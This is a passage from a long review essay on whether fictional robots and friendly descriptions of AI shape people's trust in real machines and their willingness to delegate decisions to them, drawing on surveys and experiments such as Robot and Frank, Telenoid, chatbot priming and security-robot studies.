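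The more disliked robots people remembered, the more they expected real robots to become a threat, for example by trying to free themselves from humans. The standardised coefficient was 0.28, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a very strong one. This result counts against the familiarity account, under which people who remembered more villains should have been less afraid. Remembering liked robots was not reliably linked to expecting a threat. The study's design has a weakness, because everyone answered the questions in the same order. Participants went through a list of film robots just before they rated statements about robots rising against humans, and this may have brought the films' plots to mind.

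Horstmann and Krämer also found a possible way for fiction to encourage delegation without making people fond of robots. They combined contact with real robots, reports about real robots and knowledge of fictional ones into a single measure of experience, to which fiction contributed most. People with more of this experience believed robots were more capable, and people who believed this were more likely to expect robots in their daily lives. Fictional robots are far more skilled than real ones. A viewer who overestimates a machine for this reason might give it a task out of misplaced trust in its reliability, whether or not the machines in the films were kind.

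### Remembering robots and feeling for them

Two studies that asked people to name fictional robots from memory seem to contradict each other. *The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) surveyed 379 adults with an average age of 66. The more robot films they recalled, the less anxious they were about robots. Less anxious people also tended to see robots as easier to use and to be more willing to adopt one.

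Penn State's own account, *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, adds that the link seemed to hold even when the remembered robots were not friendly helpers, which again points to familiarity. But the characters also mattered, since participants who felt more sympathy for the robots they named, or named more human-like ones, were more positive about robots in general.

Banks, who modelled her study on this one, found the same result for sympathy but not for the number of robots people could name. Among her 410 participants, who came from a wide range of ages, that number had no detectable link with any reaction to the real robot, an actor-like machine called Ray that talks in a video about whether it is a "real" robot. She offers several possible reasons for the difference. Her sample was younger, and she asked about books and games as well as films. Robots in games are often companions in combat,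 while those in recent films are more often heroes or villains with a story of their own. People had also become more used to voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners.

A simpler explanation is that Banks's test of memory was too small to find much. Judging by the statistics she reports, it included only 49 of the 410 participants. Those 49 also seem to have been unusually knowledgeable. The averages for the separate kinds of media add up to about 3.5 characters per person, but total recall averages 6.6, with a minimum of 4. The analysis therefore probably compared people who knew many robots with people who knew even more, and would have missed a modest advantage of knowing some robots over knowing hardly any.

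The study by Sundar and colleagues has a related gap at the other end, because everyone in the analysis named at least one robot film. According to Penn State, 160 participants named one, 129 named two and 90 named three, which accounts for all 379. The study therefore has no data on people whom such films never reached. Among adults aged 60 to 86, the number of titles recalled may also reflect a good memory or a general interest in technology, either of which could make a new device less daunting. The two studies do not really refute each other, and neither settles whether familiarity helps.

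The finding about sympathy is better supported because it appears in both. In Banks's data, sympathy for the remembered characters predicted reactions to Ray better than ratings of their goodness did, although the two usually went together. Participants who felt more sympathy trusted Ray's sincerity and its reliability to a similar degree. They were also more likely to credit the robot with feelings and to accept an imaginary invitation to work with it on a project, though working with a robot doesn't give it authority to act alone. The link was weak, at about 7% of shared variance.

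Banks also asked participants to explain what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. Most described machines that people program to perform tasks. These descriptions were unrelated to how good the characters participants remembered were or how much sympathy participants felt for them. Banks suggests that stories leave people with a feeling about robots that is separate from what they know about them. If she is right, a viewer can correctly describe an AI agent as software and still feel some of the goodwill toward it that they feel toward R2-D2, and a survey that covered only beliefs would not detect that goodwill.

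### Japan, and other comparisons between countries

The best-known argument that friendly characters shape a whole society concerns Japan. Generations of Japanese children have grown up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot boy created by the artist Osamu Tezuka in the 1950s, and Doraemon, a robot cat from the future who helps a schoolboy. Journalists often say these characters are why Japan welcomes robots while the West, raised on Frankenstein and the Terminator, fears them. Horstmann and Krämer draw the contrast more cautiously, writing that dangerous robots are more popular in Western stories, whereas Japanese robots may also be good and fight evil humans or other robots.

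Attitude studies give little support to the argument's assumption that Japanese people are warmer towards robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave a version of the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale to 467 people from seven countries. The American participants were the most positive, the Mexican participants were the most negative, and the Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the figures do not represent whole nations. However, a sample with so many fans of a Japanese robot is unlikely to underestimate Japanese enthusiasm for robots.

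In *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. They used questionnaires and timed tests of how quickly people pair robots or humans with other ideas, which are harder to skew toward socially acceptable answers. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots. Yet in the timed tests, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and linked weapons more strongly with robots. The researchers concluded that history, religion, economic structure and government policy probably explain the spread of robots in Japan better than attitudes do.

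The same list shows why comparing countries is a poor way to detect the influence of stories. Even if Japanese respondents had been much warmer, Doraemon would have been only one of many differences between Japan and the United States. Many popular stories also cross borders, as the Hungarian students' reliance on Hollywood shows.

Cultures may differ more in what they want from AI than in how much they like it. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues compared Chinese, European American and African American respondents. Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it. African American respondents resembled both groups in some ways. Ge and colleagues attribute the differences to how people see themselves. In their account, people who see themselves as separate from their surroundings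 want to direct AI as a tool, while people who see themselves as part of a web of relationships can more easily imagine AI as part of that web.

The claim about benevolent characters predicts a stronger wish for connection with AI and a weaker wish for control over it. Here that combination describes a difference between groups, and it may not hold within them. The Chinese respondents who most wanted connection may have wanted just as much control as other Chinese respondents. The explanation also did not involve films, and two populations can want different amounts of control over AI for reasons unrelated to fictional AI characters.

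### Who chooses to watch

People choose which films they watch, and an interest in technology could lead someone both to watch science fiction and to feel relaxed about real machines. Riek and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result.

In Horstmann and Krämer's data, people who remembered more liked robots had less general anxiety about humanoid robots, with a coefficient of −0.16. After the researchers adjusted for technical affinity, meaning how much people enjoy electronic devices, the coefficient shrank to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Technical affinity had a coefficient of −0.32, and together with people's confidence in handling technology it raised the share of explained variance from 5% to 17%. Much of the apparent benefit of knowing WALL-E and Data may therefore arise because people who enjoy technology are both less anxious about robots and more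 likely to know these characters. The adjustment did not weaken the link between disliked robots and fear of a threat.

Adjusting for technical affinity can also hide a real effect of science fiction. Some people may enjoy technology because they loved a robot film as children. If that enjoyment makes them think better of AI, adjusting for it removes part of the film's influence. A survey taken at a single moment cannot show whether the love of the film or the love of technology came first.

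Fear of robots may also affect what people watch. If people who find robots disturbing avoid films about them, comparing viewers with non-viewers will understate any fear the films cause. If they instead seek out frightening stories because the subject grips them, the comparison will overstate it, which could explain the slight extra fear among viewers in the Chapman survey.

Brewer and colleagues followed the same people over time, which removes part of the problem because each person's earlier opinion serves as the baseline. They found no overall change, which is the best survey evidence that watching science fiction in general does little to improve adults' opinion of AI. However, the study covered only six months, and most of the respondents had been watching films for decades. If liking R2-D2 in 1977 had a lasting effect on someone's opinion of AI, that effect would already be part of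 the baseline.

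## What happens when people are given a friendly story about a machine

Randomised experiments avoid the problem that people choose what they watch, but very few have used fiction about robots. In the closest test, students who saw a film about a helpful care robot understood better what such robots do, but were not detectably more willing to use one than students who saw another film. In a museum, a short story about an unusual robot made visitors more willing to have that robot at home. None of the fiction experiments described here compared a kind machine with a cruel one. When researchers made a similar comparison using short, factual-sounding descriptions of AI systems, people trusted the systems more if the description was kind.

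### A film about a care robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction* (2016), Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two films released in 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who becomes friends with his care robot. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robots and is about three journalists who set out to interview the inventor of a time machine. The films were about equally long, had the same IMDb rating and were not widely known. Students reported being about equally absorbed in them (5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale), so a difference in absorption cannot explain the results.

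Frank's robot is a benevolent AI character, since it looks after him and the film encourages viewers to like it. Its judgement is more doubtful. It goes along with his burglaries because planning them is good for his health. A viewer could grow fond of the robot and still conclude that someone should supervise it.

The analysis covers 56 students with an average age of 21. The robot film was shown to 29 of them and the control film to the other 27. Straight after the film, they rated three sets of statements on five-point scales. The first set measured how clear an idea the students had of humanoid service robots, for example whether they could name chores the robots could do for elderly people. The second measured how well the robots fitted the students' view of themselves, for example whether using robots in elderly care matched their principles. The third measured their willingness to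 buy or use a robot in their own old age or for relatives who needed care.

The researchers expected *Robot and Frank* to affect willingness indirectly, through clarity and then through connection between the robots and the self. Students who saw the film scored 1.00 points higher on clarity than the control group. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more connection, and each extra point of connection went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.70.

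The total effect, meaning the difference in willingness between the two groups, was 0.16 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.54). The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

The paper's other coefficients show why the total is smaller than the indirect effect. Among students with an equally clear idea of the robots, those who had seen *Robot and Frank* felt 0.30 points less connected to them than the control group did. Multiplied by 0.79, this takes about 0.24 points off willingness. Two minor paths add 0.07 and 0.03, so the sum is:

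0.30 − 0.24 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.16

The estimate for the negative path is too imprecise to show that the film put anyone off, but it changes how the chain should be interpreted. Appel and colleagues write that viewers of the robot film felt a closer connection to service robots, but their coefficients imply an overall difference between the two groups of only about 0.08 points. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt more connected to them, but watching the film did not noticeably increase connection overall.

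The last link in the chain, between connection and willingness, is also less informative than it looks, because it may simply reflect how similar the questions were. The two correlated at 0.82, so they shared two-thirds of their variance. One set of statements was about whether students were reluctant to imagine robots supporting elderly people, and the other was about whether they could imagine using such a robot when they were old themselves.

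About sixteen days later, the students answered the same questions online. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* still scored 0.97 points higher on clarity, and the indirect effect was 0.32. The total effect on willingness was 0.12 points, again indistinguishable from zero. One film can change what people think a real technology is for, and can do so for at least two weeks. This supports the premise that stories affect people's views of real machines, but only for knowledge of what the machines might do.

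The film may have changed students' willingness even though the experiment found no total effect. With 56 students, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about 0.7 points. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect the total effect. They also suggest that understanding a technology better can make some people more averse to it, so the film could have pulled students in both directions. The students also watched in groups of 5 to 18, and the analysis treats their answers as independent, although a lively or bored audience could have influenced everyone in the room.

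Using only one robot film creates another problem. Unlike *Safety Not Guaranteed*, *Robot and Frank* has a robot, shows it being useful to an old man, and makes it likeable. Any of these differences could have produced the clearer idea. The questionnaire asked specifically about care for the elderly, which the film shows, and a documentary or sales brochure might have had the same effect. Appel and colleagues think that a film about dangerous technology might have had more negative results, but they did not test one. Their theory predicts greater acceptance after any neutral or positive portrayal, so it treats understanding as more important than kindness.

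Care robots are also an odd subject to ask 21-year-olds about, since most of them have little reason to think about their old age. Average willingness was 2.6 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint. None of the questions were about delegating autonomy, and a student who would gladly buy a care robot might still want it to ask before giving anyone medicine.

### A story about a robot that people then met

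In an earlier experiment, reported in *Tell Me Your Story, Robot* (2013), Martina Mara, Markus Appel and colleagues found a stronger effect with a much shorter piece of fiction. The participants were 75 visitors, aged 17 to 68, to the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Linz, Austria. None had ever encountered Telenoid, the puppet-sized android used in the study. Telenoid transmits the voice and facial expressions of a human operator, so that an elderly person, for example, can hold it while talking to a distant relative.

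In the entrance hall, the researchers randomly assigned visitors to read a science fiction story in which the robot Telenoid helps two people talk, a factual leaflet, or nothing. The story and the leaflet were each one page long and covered the same points about Telenoid's appearance, functions and purpose. Each visitor then sat on a sofa with the robot on their lap and talked with it for five minutes. The museum employee who operated it did not know what the visitor had read, and asked everyone the same prepared questions, such as how they had travelled to the museum.

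Visitors who had read the story rated Telenoid's usefulness at 5.24 out of 7, compared with 4.50 after the leaflet and 3.92 after no text. Their wish to buy and use one averaged 3.95, which is only about neutral, compared with 2.74 after the leaflet and 2.94 after no text. This is a total effect, which the experiment with *Robot and Frank* did not find. But the groups had only about 24 people each, so the story's advantage over the leaflet in making people want a Telenoid could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 2.1 points.

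In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Mara and Appel used the same experiment to study the "uncanny valley", the idea that people feel uneasy about machines that look almost but not quite human. Visitors who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie than either of the other groups. They also saw it as more human-like, which statistically accounted for the reduction in eeriness. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015) adds that the story's readers found the robot more appealing. Lower eeriness, greater appeal and a stronger wish to own the robot were all measured in the same few dozen people, so these findings do not independently confirm one another.

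The leaflet makes this experiment more informative than a comparison between the story and no text. Visitors who read the story were keener to own a Telenoid than those who read nothing, but visitors who read the leaflet were not, so something about the narrative beyond the information in it seems to have mattered. It may have been the robot's kindness, or simply reading about someone using the robot for a purpose. A story in which someone used a Telenoid to deceive a lonely pensioner would have helped to separate these possibilities.

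Telenoid is also a poor test of attitudes to AI autonomy because a person speaks through it. Wanting one at home is more like wanting a better telephone than being willing to let a machine make decisions.

The two experiments' results may also differ because the museum visitors read about Telenoid and met the same robot minutes later, while the students watched a fictional robot and then answered questions about service robots in general. Viewers of *WALL-E* who set up an AI agent would have to generalize even further, from a rubbish-collecting robot to software. Appel and colleagues cite work by David Rapp and others showing that readers use information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they use information from stories with more ordinary settings. The difference in results may also be due to chance, since both estimates are so uncertain that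 the film and the story could have had equally large effects.

### Robots with a past

Other researchers have given robots a short invented biography. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, with a mallet. Some participants first read that the robot was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, and had red as his favourite colour. Others read an impersonal text about an "object" that had been around the laboratory for months, had recently got out of the building and had been "behaving oddly ever since". The rest read nothing. About half the participants saw the robot moving beforehand, and the others saw it lying still.

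On average, people hesitated for 5.4 seconds before striking Frank, 6.1 seconds before striking the object with a history and 3.5 seconds before striking the robot without a story. Both differences from the robot without a story were only just statistically significant (*p* < 0.045 and *p* < 0.047) on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Neither would clearly have been significant on the more usual two-tailed tests.

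In a later breakdown of the results, the stories had a clear effect only for the robot that lay still. People hesitated for an average of 6.5 seconds if they had read either story about it and 2.6 seconds if they had not. For the moving robot, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Darling and colleagues suggest that the stories raised expectations that the toy's simple movements did not meet. If so, a friendly story may matter less once people can watch what a machine does.

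Frank's pleasant personality does not seem to have been necessary, since people hesitated about as long before striking an impersonal object described as acting strangely. This is evidence against the premise that friendly characters specifically change how people respond to machines. Familiarity is a better explanation, because both texts gave the toy a past but only one made it likeable. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenter also told the first group to strike "Frank" and the other groups to strike "the object".

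Compassion played some part. People who scored high on a questionnaire about concern for others hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for those who scored low. With the still robot, greater concern went with longer hesitation among people who had read a story (a correlation of 0.37), but not among those who had read nothing (−0.12). People who tend to identify with characters in films and novels did not hesitate detectably longer than others, so someone may feel for a robot with a story without being easily absorbed in fiction.

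Hesitating to smash a toy is real behaviour, unlike a questionnaire rating, but it shows restraint towards the machine rather than willingness to let it act. The same distinction applies to *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić, 2024). In this online experiment with 220 people, a robot got steadily worse at a shopping task while presenting itself in a sad, funny or neutral way. The sad narrative made people more willing to help the robot. Such sympathy could lead someone to take over part of a machine's work, which is the opposite of delegating to it.

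A backstory also has to be believable. *Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education* (2025), a study about designing animal-like robots for schools, cites research in which children disbelieved some of what a robot said about its past, and recommends stories that fit the robot's abilities. A story can influence people more when a machine's behaviour is ambiguous. The same paper describes an experiment in which people in a positive frame of mind interpreted a robot's shaking as excitement, while people in a negative one interpreted it as fear.

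Being in the same room as the robot may weaken such effects. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found that how researchers presented a robot influenced how much of a mind people saw in it in virtual environments but not in real-world ones. Visitors in the museum experiment, by contrast, held a physical robot and still responded to the story. However, most were probably unsure what to make of a talking puppet that looked limbless, so the story had a lot to explain.

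### Kind and unkind descriptions of the same chatbot

In an experiment published in 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues varied only what they told participants about the motives of a chatbot for mental health support. Participants had reason to take these short statements as fact, so the experiment is not evidence about fiction.

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a study in which researchers randomly divided 310 people into three groups. They told one group that their chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it would try to deceive them, and the third that it had no motives. Participants then talked with their chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program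 from the 1960s.

People accepted the reassuring description much more readily than the alarming one. Of those told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. In the third group, 79% believed that it had no motives. Liu's explanation is that a warning invites people to make up their own minds. A chatbot that behaved politely for half an hour would also have given them little reason to believe the warning.

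Users who were told that the chatbot was caring also rated its mental health advice more highly, although the systems were identical across the groups. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, possibly because ELIZA's limitations are easy to notice, while users can more easily read care or cunning into a fluent chatbot's answers.

The description influenced the conversation as well as the ratings. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it in a more positive tone, and its replies became more positive too. The reverse happened with suspicious users, and both trends grew as the conversation went on. A user can therefore help produce the behaviour that seems to confirm a first impression. It is unclear how long this would continue, because the experiment covered only one conversation per user.

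The main finding in the abstract of MIT Media Lab's *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* is that people who came to believe the chatbot had a caring motive also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its task. This part of the result is only a correlation, since someone who enjoyed the conversation might have decided afterwards both that the chatbot cared and that it deserved trust.

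In the ASU News interview *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn says the placebo effect and science fiction about AI companions inspired the study. His co-author Ed Finn argues that the study shows how the stories people bring to an AI influence their interactions with it. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because a researcher's statement about the chatbot a person is about to use is a much more direct reason to trust it than the memory of a kind robot in a film.

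A second experiment measured trust by what people did. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (2026), participants played one round of a trust game, in which one player decides how much to hand over to another, who may or may not give something back. The researchers described the other player as either a human or an AI agent, and as either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". To separate the effects of warmth and competence, they also rated the other player's skill at the game as either 10 out of 10 or 1 out of 10.

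According to the paper's title, people trusted AI agents less when the agents seemed less warm. Playing the game comes closer to delegation than giving a rating does, because the participant gives up control over something and depends on the other player's choice. But calling a player an opponent also tells people how that player is likely to behave, so handing over less is sensible and need not reflect any feeling about the agent's character. The descriptions were either warm or cold, so it is unclear whether kindness raised trust or selfishness lowered it.

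Both experiments suggest that people's trust in an AI depends on what they believe about its intentions, but neither shows that a fictional character can give people those beliefs. Researchers could test this by showing people one of two versions of a film, identical except that the robot stays loyal in one and betrays its owner in the other, and then letting them set permissions for a real agent.

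### Presenting language models as companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three informational videos, also non-fiction, about the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible social companions with intentions of their own. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

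In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in computing to watch one of the videos or no video. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups.

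The increase was about as large for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) as for cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47). Ratings of bodily states such as tiredness, which hardly anyone attributed to the models, did not differ. Even after the video, most people were far from thinking that chatbots have feelings. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video mentioned, so viewers had done more than repeat its content. Chen and colleagues found the effect again when they repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025.

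Trust did not rise along with mind attribution. On a single question about how much they trusted the models' output, people who saw the companion video averaged 4.31 out of 7, while those who saw the tool video averaged 4.77. The groups that watched the machine video or no video fell in between. Because the question was about output, it mainly measured reliability trust, and sincerity trust might have responded differently. The machine video, not the companion video, clearly improved people's overall feelings about language models, with an average of 4.98 compared with 4.48 among people who watched no video.

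*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) found a similar separation after people talked with an AI themselves. Its 52 participants chatted with a friendly AI for five consecutive days and also completed a journaling task for comparison. They rated technology's empathy at about 68 after the chats and 52 after journaling. Their trust in chatbots was nearly the same, at 3.30 and 3.25, and the analysis favoured no difference over a difference by more than five to one.

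Experiments that make an AI seem more human have not reliably raised trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, describes several that found no effect or found one only under certain conditions. In one, describing an adviser as human-like affected whether people took its advice, but only after the researchers adjusted for how competent it seemed. In another, warmth mattered more than competence for trust in a human-like chatbot, but less for trust in a machine-like one. A friendly film robot may therefore do more to build trust in a talking companion than in software that files tax returns.

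Believing that a machine could have a mind can still make people more comfortable around it. In one experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people watched a video arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who saw the first video expected to feel more at ease in shops and restaurants with robot staff, and were more interested in a robot as a companion. When choosing which organisation should receive a donation, 50% of them picked the pro-robot one, compared with 40% of the other group, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.20). The speaker in the "no mind" video seemed more convincing and knowledgeable, so a better presenter does not explain the greater comfort.

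Chen and colleagues tested behaviour more extensively in their second experiment. The 604 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading responses from a fictitious language model called Theta. Some responses were wrong, and some contradicted themselves. One said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. The researchers counted how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

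The companion video changed what people thought a language model was, but none of the videos made a detectable difference to how often people agreed with Theta, the overall measure of reliance. Participants agreed with it 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.8% after no video, 75.1% after the machine video and 74.4% after the tool video.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because people sometimes agree with a system for reasons other than its advice. Participants agreed with Theta somewhat more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%). Its errors may have matched common misconceptions, or the difference may be due to chance.

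The machine video did affect how people handled contradictory responses. Its viewers agreed with Theta in 87% of cases when the response was consistent and only 57% when it was not. Across all groups, the figures were 85% and 62%. A reminder that a chatbot is an engineered system may make people quicker to notice, or to act on, signs that something is wrong. If this holds more widely, how people picture an AI could matter most when it makes a visible mistake, and averaging over all its answers would partly hide the effect.

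Using the model also weakened some of the companion video's effects. Half of the tests of mental capacities came before the questions to Theta, and half came after. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta's responses rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, while those who had not rated them at 5.83. Ratings of emotional capacities did not fall in the same way. A few exchanges with an unreliable system may lower people's opinion of its intelligence without making them less ready to credit it with feelings.

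Factual questions with two possible answers are a low-stakes test. Participants could read and reject each response, and Theta could not act on their behalf. Chen and colleagues list delegation among the tasks that future studies should examine.

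## Whether liking a machine leads people to hand it decisions

Liking a machine need not lead people to let it act. People hand decisions to machines they have no feelings about, such as thermostats, and keep their car keys from friends they love. The best evidence that liking might have this effect is an experiment with a security robot, in which stated good intentions seemed to matter most when the robot could use its own judgement. But when people could choose whether to give up control, their choices depended largely on whether the machine seemed capable and whether its goals matched theirs. People also followed random advice from a machine with hardly any personality almost as often as from a sociable humanoid.

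### Liking a machine and wanting to check its work

Enjoying a machine's company carries little risk, but letting it act exposes the user to its mistakes. Someone who finds an assistant charming can laugh when it suggests a flight from the wrong airport, but if it has already bought the ticket, the mistake costs money. The user may then start checking every booking without liking the assistant any less.

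Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, found a gap of this kind when they asked 163 students at a German university to imagine having a robot called VIVA at home. VIVA was a social robot still in development, about as tall as a primary-school child. The researchers randomly assigned each student to read about one of two versions. The first moved around the flat on command and played music when its owner asked. The second moved around on its own, noticed its owner's nod and suggested music itself.

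Students rated the more autonomous version of VIVA as more likeable, at 5.18 out of 7 compared with 4.76 for the other version. But they trusted the two versions about equally, and were no more willing to live with the more autonomous one. Across both groups, only 43 of the 163 students wanted VIVA at home, although 121 were happy to meet it in another study.

This is a weak test of delegation. Even the "very autonomous" VIVA asked before it played anything, and students rated it only slightly more autonomous than the obedient one (4.55 against 4.18). The experiment also varied the robot's autonomy and measured how much students liked it, whereas the claim about benevolent characters is that liking an AI makes people more willing to grant it autonomy. Still, students found the more autonomous robot more likeable but no more welcome.

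The students also listed their good and bad thoughts about living with VIVA. Help with everyday life came up 241 times and companionship 92 times. Privacy was the most common worry, with 143 mentions, followed by dependence on the robot, with 81. Only 22 entries were about the robot posing a threat, for example by "becoming autonomous". A kind robot in a film might ease the fear of such a threat, but it gives viewers no reason to think that a real robot's recordings will stay private.

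Students who listed more good things about VIVA tended to think it more benevolent (a correlation of 0.27) but not more reliable (0.04). Those who listed more bad things tended to think it less reliable (−0.28), with no clear difference in how benevolent they found it. If people judge other machines in the same way, fondness for friendly robots could make users trust the robots' sincerity more but leave them just as worried about mistakes. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of inner conflict about VIVA was associated with 45% higher odds of refusing to live with it.

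A robot's autonomy can itself make people uneasy. In earlier research reviewed by Stapels and Eyssel, people associated autonomous robots with relief from chores, but also felt that the robots threatened their safety and their sense of what makes humans special. Those who felt threatened were more opposed to robotics research. A gentle, humanlike character such as Data could reduce worry about safety but increase worry about human uniqueness, so its overall effect on willingness to delegate is hard to predict.

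People also care what position a machine holds. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a University of Toronto experiment in which 32 people met Pepper, a humanoid robot. They were more likely to trust its help when the researchers introduced it as an assistant to a human in charge than as the figure in charge. In *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, a large survey, the functions that respondents found more threatening included sorting patients by urgency and turning people away from a building, both of which involve the robot making a decision about a person. The typical respondent still rated the threat as only medium.

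Many of the best-loved film robots are assistants. Someone who loves R2-D2 may want a machine that helps people the way he helps a pilot. That wish could include giving the machine a fair amount of autonomy, since R2-D2 often acts on his own initiative, but it does not extend to letting a machine decide which patients see the doctor first.

### A security robot with good intentions

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues have tested whether a machine's stated motives affect trust in it, using a robot that guards a checkpoint. *Trusting Robocop* used a video in which the robot checks three men's badges and lets two in. The third man looks confused and comes closer to scan his badge again, and the robot drives him off with a dazzling strobe light. The researchers designed the scene so that viewers could not be sure whether the man or the robot was at fault.

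*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) showed 320 people a video of an autonomous security robot. The researchers varied whether the robot was reliable and which of four social intentions they attributed to it, giving eight versions. They measured trust (people's willingness to make themselves vulnerable to the robot) separately from trustworthiness (people's view of its qualities).

Reliability influenced both trust and trustworthiness, while the reported effect of stated intent was on trustworthiness. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review, adds that people thought the robot was more benevolent and principled when its stated intent was to sacrifice itself than when it stated another intent. The results give no sign that this better opinion of the robot made people more willing to depend on it, but with about 80 people for each intent, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

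*Trusting Robocop* also found that greater trust in a robot did not always come with a greater desire to use it. Women trusted the robot more than men did but were no keener to see robots like it in use. Participants' average desire for one was 3.46 out of 5 at a military base and 2.00 at home. People evidently consider where a robot would be used as well as the robot itself, and good intentions may not be enough to make them want an armed one at home.

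Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, tested something closer to the claim about benevolent characters. They described an autonomous security robot to 340 people and varied its intent and its decision authority, meaning how much it could decide for itself. People trusted the robot more when its intent was benevolent than when it was self-protective. On several measures, the effect of intent also depended on the robot's authority, and the researchers conclude that intent may matter most when the robot has discretion to act on it.

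This result is the nearest existing evidence for the claim, because it connects a machine's perceived kindness with its freedom to act. Good intentions make little difference in a machine that can only follow a script. *Responsible (use of) AI*, which discusses the result, gives the example of a rescue robot that tells an injured person it wants to help and then drives past because it cannot leave its programmed route. When a machine can choose its route, its motives affect what happens, so it is reasonable to care about them. By this logic, a friendly character should increase trust in an AI agent more than trust in a calculator.

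However, the finding that a robot's intent matters more when it has discretion fits two different patterns. Suppose people rate their trust in a robot without discretion at 4 out of 7, whatever its motives. Discretion might raise trust in the benevolent robot to 5 and leave trust in the self-protective one at 4, which would mean that people welcome autonomy in a kind machine. Or it might leave trust in the benevolent robot at 4 and lower trust in the self-protective one to 3, which would mean that kindness only prevents alarm. In both cases, intent makes a one-point difference, and only when the robot has discretion. The first pattern would support the claim much more strongly than the second.

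Lyons and colleagues also set the robot's level of authority themselves. They asked participants how much they trusted the robot with that authority, so the study did not measure how much authority participants would have given it.

People seem to trust machines that have power over them less when they doubt the machines' goodwill. Li and Bitterly (2022), in *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management*, compared human managers with software that manages workers. In supportive workplaces, people thought the software was less benevolent than a human manager and trusted it less. Perceived benevolence was still linked to trust after the researchers controlled for ability and integrity. In abusive workplaces, people distrusted both equally. Kind fictional machines could in principle make an algorithmic boss more acceptable if they reduced people's doubts about software's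 goodwill.

Changing people's view of a machine's benevolence is not easy, though. The dissertation *Understanding affective trust in AI* reports an online experiment with ten AI applications. Some participants read that each application was "augmented intelligence" that "collaborates with" its user, while others read that it was "artificial intelligence". The friendlier wording did not change how benevolent people thought the applications were or how much they trusted them emotionally.

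A film gives people different information from these descriptions about the machine in front of them. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* cites the argument that automation has no intentions, so people who call it benevolent are really judging its designer. On this view, a statement that a robot will protect visitors is useful information about its programmers. WALL-E's kindness shows what Pixar's writers wanted, not the motives of a company that sells a shopping agent. But a film can show a machine acting on its good intentions for an hour or more, sometimes at great sacrifice, which a sentence in a questionnaire cannot do. The security robot experiments therefore do not show whether a film's effect would be weaker or stronger.

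### Choosing whether to hand over control

Some of Banks's participants accepted an imaginary invitation to work with a robot, but they had nothing to lose by saying yes. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) recruited 400 people online to supervise a simulated drone in a game where bad choices lost points and high scorers had a chance of an extra $10. In each round, the drone had to go to one of two locations. In the searching task, for example, one location might have more targets but worse weather, which raised the risk of failure. Participants could let the drone decide or give up some points to decide themselves.

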